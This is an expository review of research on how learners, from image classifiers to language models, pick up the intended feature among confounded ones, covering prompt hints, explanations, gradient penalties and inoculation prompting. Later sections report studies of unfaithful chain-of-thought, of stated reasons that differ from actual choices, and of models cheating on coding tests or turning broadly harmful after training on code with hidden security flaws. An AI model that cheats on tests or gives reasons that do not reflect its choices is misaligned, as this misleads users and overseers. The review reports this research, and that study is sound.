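Newer models have managed simple searches without examples to copy. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024, later extended to models from 2025) used a text game in which an object earns a reward if it has one hidden feature, such as "blue". The model tries objects one at a time and gets only as many attempts as the best possible search would need. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 performed almost as well as that search. When two features had to occur together, such as blue and cube, most models did much worse, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still came close to the optimum.

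They also used Alchemy, a game whose hidden rules stay the same for ten trials, so players can experiment in early trials and use what they learn in later ones. Without help, no model improved significantly over the trials, though Gemini 2.5 did well from the first trial. When the researchers asked for a written summary after each trial, three of the four models improved significantly. As with Chinchilla's explanations, writing down what the experiments had shown helped the models use it. After an unannounced rule change, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered their earlier performance if they wrote summaries and had some general information about the game, but their performance collapsed without these aids.

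*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a task from developmental psychology. Certain objects switch on a machine, and the learner places objects on it to find out which ones work and by what rule. Either of two objects is enough under an "or" rule, while an "and" rule requires both. With four objects and two possible rules, the learner starts with 32 hypotheses.

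| Learner | "Or" rule: objects and rule both right | "And" rule: objects and rule both right |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5, a model from 2025, did better than the average person under both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that it scored below the best human participants under the "and" rule, but they defined that group as people who got everything right. The low scores at the bottom of the table come from models that have since been superseded, so they don't show a limit on language models in general. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that all of its language model agents solved the "or" version in every run.

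In the human experiments, some participants only watched, seeing exactly the tests and outcomes that another participant had produced. Under the "and" rule, 45% of these observers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who chose the tests. In a third group, people proposed their own tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. People made better use of the same data when they had chosen the tests to answer their own questions.

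### Whether passive data can teach causes

The success of imitators and language models seems to conflict with a well-known argument by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, divides causal questions into three levels:

1. Association, written P(y | x), is the probability of y when one sees x.
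2. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y when someone sets x.
3. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if x had been different.

In Pearl's causal hierarchy, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl writes that facts about interventions "cannot be inferred from passive observations alone, regardless of how big the data". In the confounded odd-one-out task, for example, the training data cannot be used to determine whether choosing an object would earn a reward if someone made it unique in shape alone.

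Pearl concludes that machine learning systems based on statistics cannot reason about actions, experiments or explanations. He thinks this holds whatever they optimise, as long as they make "no reference to the world outside the data".

Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data need not be observational. Experimental results in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads them. Internet text also contains many descriptions of people changing something and reporting what happened. A system trained on such records can learn a procedure for experimenting, then apply it when it can act. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that explanations could supply the reference to the outside world that Pearl asks for, though this works only if the explainer knows something about that world, for example from an experiment.

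This reply is consistent with Pearl's formal point. Recordings of earlier episodes contain no information about which dimension will be rewarded in the next one, and the imitators did badly when they could not intervene at test time. But his broader conclusion does not follow, because a system can learn from passive data how to find out something the data do not contain. Lampinen and colleagues add that active learning is often more effective and that confounding remains a serious difficulty. Their tests used small systems with few variables and no feedback loops.

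Pearl has since revised part of his position. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had not considered that training text might contain causal information. He said the restrictions between levels no longer hold when the data are text. He still denied that ChatGPT has a causal model, and predicted that it would have to be prompted from scratch for a new problem with the same causal structure. Chinchilla's success with a held-out dimension is some evidence against that prediction, although the new problem was very similar to the examples.

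Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He argued that an agent can learn the effects of actions it has tried, but cannot infer the effect of an untried action or of two actions together. The experiments above do not settle this, because the imitators could intervene on D before they had to use it, and GPT-5 could put both objects on the machine at once. A direct test would be to let a learner try each action separately and then ask it to predict their combined effect.

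## Language models told which feature matters

Unlike the odd-one-out agents, a language model has already learned the word "shape" from its training text, so a designer may be able to name the relevant attribute in one sentence. But the same training leaves the model with strong feature biases, which that sentence may have to overcome.

Many experiments on this question use in-context learning. The prompt contains a few labelled examples followed by a new case, which the model then labels. The model's weights do not change, so the prompt can only affect how the model uses features it already extracts.

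### Sixteen examples that fit two rules

Si and colleagues built the closest text counterpart to the confounded odd-one-out test. In one version, the prompt contained eight positive film reviews labeled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labeled 0, so sentiment and topic both predicted every label. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 reviews in which the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

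They repeated this for other features and for three more tasks: detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each task had a default feature (the one its dataset was made for) and several distractors, such as length or the final punctuation mark. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, davinci and text-davinci-002. Only text-davinci-002 had been trained to follow instructions.

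Without any hint about the intended feature, both models usually followed sentiment in the reviews. They differed more on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the distractor was the text's genre, such as government documents or fiction, davinci followed genre in 88.5% of test cases and text-davinci-002 in 34.1%. Models with different earlier training therefore learned opposite rules from the same kind of confounded examples.

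The researchers tried four ways of indicating the intended feature:

- An instruction at the start of the prompt told the model which feature to predict.
- An explanation stood between each example and its label, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1."
- Meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long", replaced 1 and 0.
- Disambiguating examples, in which the label followed the intended feature and contradicted the other one, replaced half of the 16 examples.

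The table shows how often each model followed the intended feature without a hint, and the change in percentage points with each type of hint.

| Hint | Default feature, davinci | Default feature, text-davinci-002 | Distractor, davinci | Distractor, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
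| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The averages for the default feature leave out the sentiment task, where the models had almost no room to improve. Instructions had little effect on davinci, as one would expect of a model that wasn't trained to follow them.

Explanations moved text-davinci-002 by 33.8 points towards the distractor but by only 6.9 towards the default feature, largely because the model already followed the default feature more often without them. With explanations, it followed the intended feature in 64.3% of cases when that was the distractor and 66.0% when that was the default. Agents trained on explanations in the confounded odd-one-out task followed the named dimension in 86% to 96% of tests. Adding a few sentences to a prompt takes far fewer resources than that training, but it controlled the choice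 less reliably.

#### Why some biases resisted

Si and colleagues conclude that hints work best when a model has only a weak bias or already favours the intended feature. Their results for text-davinci-002 on reviews suggest that the strength of the bias only partly explains how well hints work. The table shows how often the model followed the distractor instead of sentiment when the distractor was the intended feature.

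| Distractor | No hint | Instruction | Explanation | Label words | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Length | 1.4% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 72.3% | 23.9% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | about 15% | 49.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The model had a strong bias against all four distractors, but a single instruction was enough to make it sort by topic. The instruction changed the odds of sorting by topic from about 12 to 1 against to 90 to 1 in favour, a factor of roughly 1,100. For punctuation, the factor was only about 20. If the model had treated all instructions as equally strong evidence, and only its prior beliefs about the features had differed, the two factors would have been similar.

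In the punctuation task with disambiguating examples, the model followed sentiment in 98% of the tests, even though sentiment gave the wrong label for eight of the 16 examples and punctuation gave the right label for all of them. A learner that worked out the rule from the examples would have abandoned sentiment. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may partly consist of recognising a familiar task, and sorting reviews by sentiment or topic is much more familiar than sorting them by their last character.

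Some features may also be hard for the model to detect. The researchers suggest this as a reason hints had little effect when the distractor was the overlap in wording between two sentences. But it cannot explain every failure. In the question-answering task, one distractor was whether a question used a form of "be" or of "do". Instructing the model to use this feature lowered the share of cases in which it followed the feature from 20.3% to 16.5%, whereas using "be" and "do" as the label words raised the share to 99.9%. The model could therefore detect the difference, but the instruction did not make it use the feature.

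### The same question for models of 2026

Both GPT-3 models are long out of date, and the nearest equivalent test on current models uses images. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) combined two or three objects in one image so that each cue indicated a different object. An image might show one animal on the left and another on the right, or an object with the name of a different object written across it. The model had to choose the best description from 16 options. These tests include no confounded examples, so they measure a model's existing bias and whether naming a cue can change it.

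The table shows the results for Gemma-4-12B, one of Google's openly available models. The neutral prompt did not mention any cue.

| Cue | Chosen with the neutral prompt | Chosen when the prompt named this cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right half of the image | 27.8% | 100.0% |
| Written word | 6.6% | 98.7% |
| Foreground | 51.9% | 75.7% |
| Background | 48.1% | 68.1% |
| Fine detail (high spatial frequencies) | 55.9% | 66.7% |
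| Blue colour channel | 13.1% | 17.9% |
| Amplitude, as opposed to phase, of the image's frequencies | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The model's strong bias towards the object over the written word disappeared when the prompt named the word. Its bias between foreground and background was weak, but naming one of them had a much smaller effect. In the GPT-3 results for topic and punctuation, the strength of the original bias also poorly predicted how much a sentence could change it.

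To find out why prompts had little effect on some cues, Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the image representation that the vision system passes to the language model. Several of these cues were only weakly present in it. If a cue is missing from that representation, no wording of the prompt can restore it. They then added a few trainable vectors to the vision system and left the rest of the model unchanged. With this change, the models chose the intended cue 87% to 99% of the time for foreground against background and for spatial frequency, compared with at most 68% when the same models were prompted. The odd-one-out agents had a similar advantage over a prompted model, because training on explanations could change their visual encoder.

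Five examples in the prompt were much less effective than naming the cue. When the cue was the written word, Gemma-4-12B reached 39.1% with examples and 98.7% with a direct request. Examples meant to favour the top picture made a smaller Gemma model choose it less often (4.6% of the time, down from 48.9%). With examples favouring the bottom picture, it chose the bottom one 95.4% of the time. It apparently learned to choose the bottom picture whichever one the examples favoured.

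Examples can still help models that process only text. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared prompts with two, four or eight examples, drawn either from a pool that fitted several rules or from one that fitted only one. Two models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, were more accurate on both tasks when the examples came from the single-rule pool, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples.

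### Explanations that justify one answer at a time

The explanations in Si and colleagues' prompts all named the same feature. Most research on explanations in prompts instead uses ones that each justify the answer to a single example, without stating a general rule. Researchers hope the model will then reason similarly about new cases rather than rely on superficial patterns.

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, gave five language models eight examples each, with or without explanations. Most of the test sets were adversarial, meaning their designers chose cases where superficial patterns lead to wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy for three of the models.

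| Explanations in the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Written by people | 53.5% | 57.7% | 66.2% |
| Written by ChatGPT without examples | 46.4% | 48.1% | 66.0% |
| Written by ChatGPT after seeing a few human ones | 57.1% | 63.6% | 69.7% |

Explanations written by people raised the average for only two of the five models, while explanations that ChatGPT wrote, using a few human ones as examples, raised it for all five. In a separate comparison, three out of four human judges preferred ChatGPT's explanations to the human ones. So the content and style of an explanation matter, even when every version is meant to justify the same correct answer.

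Newer models gained less from this method. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Google's Gemini. On one difficult adversarial set, explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.7% to 75.6%. But asking it to think step by step, without explanations, raised its accuracy to 74.9%, and did slightly better than the explanations on two related sets. GPT-4o could evidently produce on its own most of the reasoning that the explanations were meant to teach.

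Honda and Oka improved the result further by including an explanation for every possible answer, right or wrong, and telling the model to choose the answer with the most valid reasoning. GPT-4o then scored 77.4% on the same adversarial set. However, on ordinary question pairs similar to the examples in the prompt, its accuracy in recognising paraphrases fell from 83.7% without explanations to 78.9%. This trade-off is reasonable only if the model's inputs are likely to differ from the examples.

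### Training models to write rationales

In *When Can Models Learn from Explanations?* (2021), Hase and Bansal distinguished three roles for explanations in training a language model. An explanation can be an input the model receives, a target it has to produce, or a prior that constrains what it may learn. They argued that the input role was the most promising. Retrieving relevant explanations helped greatly on an artificial task they designed, but not on three existing datasets. The explanations in the prompts above are inputs. Two studies from 2022 and 2023 used explanations as targets, as the odd-one-out experiments did, and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

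#### A planted cue and a rationale before the answer

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, deliberately confounded their training data. For each task they selected 1,000 examples in which a spurious feature was always present with one answer and always absent with the other. For example, every true claim might be long and every false one short. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, continuing its training on these examples. They trained one version to give only the answer and another to give an explanation first, using explanations written by people. At test time, the second version wrote its own explanation before answering.

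In the test data, the planted feature was no longer paired with one answer. The table gives averages over four planted features: the length of the text, a present-tense verb, a plural noun, and membership in a group of texts that another program judged similar. The correlation measures how closely the model's answers followed the planted feature, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

| Task | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, explanation first | Correlation, answer only | Correlation, explanation first |
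|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more sensible sentence | 91.9% | 91.7% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Judge whether a claim is true | 69.1% | 79.1% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 71.4% | 84.4% | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Detect offensive posts | 67.9% | 70.4% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Explanations helped most where the model would otherwise have relied heavily on the planted feature. When length was confounded with the truth of a claim, explanations raised accuracy from 60.4% to 80.2% and lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.33. GPT-3 hardly used the planted features when choosing the more sensible sentence without explanations, so there was little to correct in that task.

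These explanations, too, each justified a single answer. A typical one said that snowsuits are too thick for hot weather. But to write such a sentence, a model has to process the meaning of the text, and sentence length doesn't help it predict the words. Similarly, predicting sentences about texture forced the odd-one-out agents to represent texture.

#### Natural correlations and a rationale after the answer

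Ross and colleagues, whose modest gains with 1,000 examples appear earlier, used correlations that already existed in two datasets rather than planting cues. In the dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, they found 3,496 features, mostly single words, that had a statistically significant correlation with an answer. The dataset of common-sense questions had only 43. They trained more than 700 models, using 1,000 to 100,000 examples from the first dataset and up to 7,598 from the second.

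The models gave the answer first and the rationale afterwards, because earlier work had found that this order improved performance. With larger training sets, rationales made most of the BART and GPT-2 models worse on sentence pairs where the correlated words suggested the wrong answer. The largest BART model was the exception, and results for the T5 models were mixed. The test had only 333 difficult pairs, so the gain of about two percentage points with 1,000 examples corresponds to about seven pairs.

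#### What could explain the difference

How much explanations help probably depends largely on how strongly the planted feature predicts the answer. When it predicts every answer, only the explanation can indicate the right rule. Ludan and colleagues also weakened one planted feature step by step, and found that training with explanations beat training on answers alone only when the correlation between the feature and the answer was above about 0.8. Without a planted feature, explanations lowered GPT-3's accuracy in three of the four tasks, by between 1.4 and 4 points.

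More data should reduce the benefit of rationales when the correlations are imperfect, because a large dataset contains many examples that contradict the shortcut. Rationales might then become unnecessary, but this does not explain why they would do harm. Ludan and colleagues suggest that producing explanations competes with learning to give the right answer, especially in small models. They trained on at most 1,000 examples, so their study does not show whether explanations in a larger dataset would also have harmed GPT-3.

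Model size accounts for much of the remaining difference. The largest model in Ross and colleagues' study had 774 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest GPT-3. In the study by Ludan and colleagues, explanations improved average accuracy on the test data by 6.9 points for the largest GPT-3 but by only 1.8 points for the smallest, which had 2.7 billion parameters. Small versions of BART and T5 relied less on the planted features when they learned to write explanations, but did not become more accurate. The two studies therefore found fairly similar results for models of similar size.

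The quality of the human rationales is a less likely explanation, because for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, both studies took them from the same collection. The model-written rationales may have differed in quality, since larger models generally write better ones. Ludan and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on explanations it had written itself when given ten human examples and the correct answers. These explanations improved accuracy by 8.3 and 10.1 points on two tasks, while human explanations improved it by 10.0 and 13.1 points.

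GPT-3 gained an average of 10.25 points with the correct explanations, but only 2.85 when each example had an explanation from a different example with the same answer. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the explanation fitting the case, as it did in Ross and colleagues' study and the odd-one-out task. Ludan and colleagues suggest that the smaller gain may occur because irrelevant explanations distract the model from the planted feature.

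The two studies also differ in whether the rationale comes before or after the answer, and neither compared the two orders. The rationale can influence the answer only if it comes first.

### Whether the rationale produces the answer

A language model writes from left to right, and each new word depends only on the text before it. Let x be the question, r the rationale and y the answer. The probability of producing both is:

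- answer first: P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)
- rationale first: P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

If a model gives its answer before its rationale, the rationale cannot affect the answer. Training on rationales can still change the answer, but only by changing the weights that produce both, as with the language head of the odd-one-out agents. If the rationale comes first, it can affect the answer, but the model can still base the answer directly on x. A sensible rationale followed by a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the rationale led to the answer.

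Shortcuts make a model more likely to bypass its own reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with written intermediate steps. In some problems, one number had a special value that correlated directly with the solution. Throughout training, the models skipped steps more often on these problems than on the test set as a whole.

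#### What reasoning training changes in agents

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of an agent's improvement from training depends on the reasoning it writes. Their agents were language models that carried out household tasks in a text world, did simple science experiments, or called software functions. During training, the models learned to write their reasoning and then an action. At test time, the researchers compared the action a model gave after writing its reasoning with the action it gave when it had to skip the reasoning.

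Throughout training, the agents chose better actions after reasoning than without it, so the reasoning was useful. But both kinds of action improved at about the same rate, and they agreed more and more often. The agents could therefore use much of what they had gained from training on reasoning without writing any.

This resembles the result for the odd-one-out agents, which used what they had learned from explanations without producing any at test time. But this study's training also corrected actions directly. That correction alone could have improved the immediate actions, so the comparison does not show how much the written reasoning contributed to them.

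Liu and colleagues then replaced an agent's reasoning with randomly chosen reasoning that supported a different action. As training went on, agents more often kept the action that the original prompt suggested. The researchers interpret this as growing reliance on the prompt. It could also reflect competence, since a better agent should be less likely to act on reasoning that does not fit its situation. A stricter test would change only one relevant detail in the agent's own reasoning.

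Their explanation of the trend starts from the length of the prompt, which contains the task, the history of earlier actions and the latest observation. While the model produces an action, nearly 80% of its attention, the weight it gives to each earlier piece of text, goes to the prompt and the rest to the reasoning. Let α_i be the attention to piece i, v_i the information it contributes and L the error in the action. Then, for a single attention unit:

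∂L/∂v_i = α_i × δ

Here δ is the same for every piece, so each piece is corrected in proportion to the attention it gets. A long prompt therefore receives most of the correction, and training strengthens the direct route from prompt to action. Consistent with this, agreement between immediate and reasoned answers did not increase during training on mathematics and medical questions, where the prompts are short.

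Liu and colleagues tried to weaken the direct route by leaving the action uncorrected in 30% of the training examples, so those examples taught only the reasoning. On unfamiliar household tasks, this raised the success rate after reinforcement learning from 0.44 to 0.52 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.86 to 0.89 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The advantage of reasoning before acting over acting immediately also generally grew in the household and science tasks, but results for function calling were more mixed.

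#### Whether the stated reason matches the choice

A reason could describe a choice correctly even if it did not produce that choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this by having a model choose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. Each attribute was low, medium or high, and neither option was better in every respect. After choosing, the model said which attribute had mattered most.

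The researchers used 400 of these problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. If p is the probability of choosing option A, and d_f is the number of levels by which A is better than B on attribute f, their formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β_0 + Σ_f β_f × d_f

For example, suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 1, and β_0 is zero. If A is one level better on efficacy, B is one level better on safety, and they are otherwise equal, the sum is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The formula therefore predicts A, and efficacy counts as the attribute behind the choice.

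The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new problems, averaged over three topics and eight versions of four models, including GPT-5-mini. The attribute that the model named matched the one from the formula in 61.0% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from naming one of the four at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models almost never named the irrelevant attribute.

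Part of the mismatch comes from the formula. When it predicts the wrong option, the inferred reason is an attribute that favours that option, while the model will usually name one that favours the option it chose. If the stated and inferred reasons never matched in those 19.6% of cases, they would match in 61.0/80.4, or about 76%, of the others. On that most favourable assumption, they would still differ in about a quarter of the choices that the formula predicted correctly.

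## Telling the learner what to ignore

A designer who knows about a confound can tell the learner which attribute to use or which spurious feature to ignore. "Use shape" and "ignore colour" are equivalent if only colour and shape are confounded, but not in the confounded odd-one-out task, where texture also predicts the reward. There, "use shape" rules out both colour and texture, while "ignore colour" leaves shape and texture. Suppose a learner trusts the designer completely and starts with the probabilities used earlier, 0.6 for colour and 0.2 each for shape and texture. It would give shape a probability of 1 after hearing "use shape", but only 0.5 after hearing "ignore colour". With n confounded features, the designer has to rule out n − 1 of them to convey as much as naming the right one.

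If the designer rules out only some of the spurious features, the learner's feature bias determines which of the remaining features it uses. For example, when Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the confounded features, their image classifiers relied mainly on size.

Ruling features out is still sometimes useful. People often can't say how they recognise a camel, but they know the sand behind it is irrelevant. And if the right answer depends on several attributes, naming just one could lead the learner to neglect the others.

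### Marking irrelevant inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built this kind of advice into the training of a classifier. A person marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and the training algorithm penalises the network for being sensitive to them. Let A_nd be 1 if input d should be irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The loss is:

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

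The first term is cross-entropy, where ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term measures how much a small change in a marked input would change the predictions. The last term discourages large weights θ. The researchers considered rewarding sensitivity to relevant inputs instead. But a confident model may rightly be insensitive to small changes in relevant inputs, and nobody knows in advance how sensitive it should be.

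The earlier calculation with two signals shows what the penalty does. Colour had a strength of 3 and shape a strength of 1, and training ended with weights of 1.5 for colour and 0.5 for shape. A model with weights of 0 and 5 would fit the training data equally well. With two classes, the derivative in the penalty equals (1 − 2p) times the weight of the marked input, where p is the predicted probability of the correct answer. If the designer marks colour and λ₁ is 1, the two models compare as follows:

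| | Weights 1.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the correct answer in training | 5 | 5 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Penalty for sensitivity to colour | 2.19 | 0 |
| Score for shape's answer when colour disagrees | −4 | 5 |

Only the penalty favours the model that uses shape. But suppose there were also a texture signal with a strength of 2, and the designer marked only colour. If the penalty kept the colour weight at zero, texture would contribute 4 to the final score and shape 1, so the model would rely on texture.

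In one experiment, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez trained networks to sort 25-pixel images into two classes, which either of two rules could separate perfectly. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The networks always learned the rule about corners, but switched to the other rule when the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant. The researchers had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included some of the marked images.

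On the same images, telling networks to ignore every pixel except the three in the top row, which amounts to naming the right feature, helped them learn from less data. Telling them to ignore only the corners rules out the wrong feature and so points to the same rule, but it made accuracy worse until the dataset was fairly large. The networks still had to learn without guidance that the other 18 pixels were useless.

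For a more realistic test, the researchers added a grey patch to pictures of handwritten digits. In training, the shade of the patch depended on the digit, and at test time it was random. An ordinary network scored 55%, compared with 96% for the same type of network on digits without patches. Marking the patches as irrelevant brought accuracy back to that level. Validation data with the same confound can't be used to find a good value for λ₁, so the researchers recommend making the penalty about as large as the cross-entropy.

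A mask can only mark positions. An object's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no mask could have singled out colour for the odd-one-out agents to ignore. Masks work better when each input has its own meaning, as with the columns of a medical table or the state variables from which a robot learns a reward.

### Pointing to the right region instead

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that penalising wrong reasons does not necessarily teach a network the right ones. They also think it is easier to point out the right reason than to list every mistake a model might make. In their method, a person marks the region that justifies the label, such as a bird's beak, and training alternates between two steps:

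1. The network learns from the labels in the usual way.
2. The network processes each image again with everything outside the marked region blanked out. Training then adjusts one extra layer so that the features from the full image become more like those from the marked region.

They keep the steps apart because the gradients of the two errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel when added together.

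To test the method, they added squares to the training images. Simple drawings of foxes had a square in the top left corner, and drawings of cats had one in the top right. Triangles pointing up had a square on the left, and triangles pointing down had one on the right. In photographs of two similar bird species, the square was red for one species and green for the other. The table shows accuracy on test images without squares, where guessing would give 50%.

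| Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 foxes and cats | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| 100 triangles | 60.6% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| 60 birds | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

More training drawings with squares did not help networks that had only labels. Increasing the number of fox and cat drawings from 50 to 1,000 raised these networks' accuracy from 59.4% to 83.7% when there were no squares in training, but with squares it went from 62.0% to 60.1%. The squares also affected the two-step method, which reached 90.3% on 1,000 drawings without them. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot force a network to use only the marked region.

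The gradient penalty did much worse here than on the digits with grey patches. The datasets were far smaller and the networks were of a different type. The researchers also tried nine combinations of learning rates for their own method but report only one rate for the penalty, which may account for part of the gap. The test images had no squares, rather than squares that favoured the wrong answer, so the test measures how much of the right rule a network had learned but not which rule it would follow if the two conflicted.

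### Asking for the shortcut during training

Tao and Shokri point out that a designer who knows the spurious feature could remove it from the training data. Removing a grey patch is easy, but removing something like the subject of a restaurant review is harder. In 2025, two groups introduced an alternative called inoculation prompting. In the training prompts, the developer tells a language model to use the shortcut, then fine-tunes the model on the same answers as before and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

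Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this on sentiment analysis. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The prompt listed the topics each review mentioned. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data had the opposite correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would lose accuracy.

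Their six inoculation prompts told the model during training to use the spurious cue. One was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." Averaged over at least ten training runs, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and even the worst did substantially better than training without one. Telling an ordinarily trained model at test time that scores could range from 0 to 4 regardless of category helped much less, with only a slight improvement.

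As a control, the researchers replaced "ambiance" in the training prompt with "food" or "shoe size". These versions did much worse, so making the training prompt differ from the test prompt was not enough.

They also measured how strongly each instruction made the model rely on ambiance before any fine-tuning, by subtracting its accuracy on reviews with the reverse correlation from its accuracy on reviews with the training correlation. This measure correlated at 0.90 with accuracy after inoculation. In three other settings (cheating on coding tests, agreeing with users' mistakes and writing abusive replies), the corresponding correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69.

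The odd-one-out agents had to predict sentences about colour, which made them rely more on colour. Llama instead received a sentence about ambiance as an input, and this made it rely less on ambiance. Llama already understood the sentence and no longer had it at test time.

### Why asking for a shortcut can prevent it

The proposed mechanism is that the instruction already produces the unwanted behaviour, so training has little left to correct. Wichers and colleagues express this in a formula:

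T_after − T_before = k × (T* − T_prompted)

Here T is the strength of a trait, such as reliance on ambiance. T_before and T_after are its strengths without the instruction, before and after training. T_prompted is its strength in the original model with the instruction, and T* is the strength that the training data reward. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

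Suppose, for example, that a model's reliance on ambiance is 10 out of 100 before training, that the data reward a level of 80, and that k is 1. An instruction about shoe size leaves the original model at 10, so training adds 70 and the model ends at 80. An instruction about ambiance might raise the original model to 75, so training adds only 5 and the model ends at 15 without the instruction. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar result for preference training, where the prompt accounts for part of the reward and only the rest changes the model.

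Wichers and colleagues tested eight traits, such as brevity and optimism, and found that k was usually close to 1. The formula also predicts that if an instruction brings out a desirable trait as well, the model will learn less of that trait. This happened when they trained a model on playful and empathetic answers while asking for playfulness. The request also kept the model from learning empathy.

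Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) provide further support in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. In another experiment, they taught a smaller model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Inoculation prompts that depended on this knowledge worked only after the model had learned it.

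They also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. A training prompt that mentioned the flaws prevented most of this, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention them had no such effect.

#### The instruction as a new confound

The mechanism does not explain every result. Wichers and colleagues found that some requests to cheat on coding tests worked as inoculation prompts even for a model that had never been trained to follow instructions and didn't cheat when asked.

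A competing explanation is that an instruction present in every training example is perfectly confounded with the rewarded behaviour, so the model can learn to show that behaviour only when it sees the instruction. Any fixed sentence could have this effect, even an irrelevant one. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, looked for this effect in seven experimental setups. In five of them, irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about Venus, suppressed some of the traits the model would otherwise have shown at test time. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the desirable trait along with the unwanted one. Using thousands of rewordings instead of one fixed sentence usually restored the desirable trait, but often restored much of the unwanted one too.

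Riché and Warncke nevertheless conclude that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method works well. Irrelevant prompts did not suppress either trait in the Spanish and capitals setup, which supports their conclusion. They generally trained only one model per condition, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

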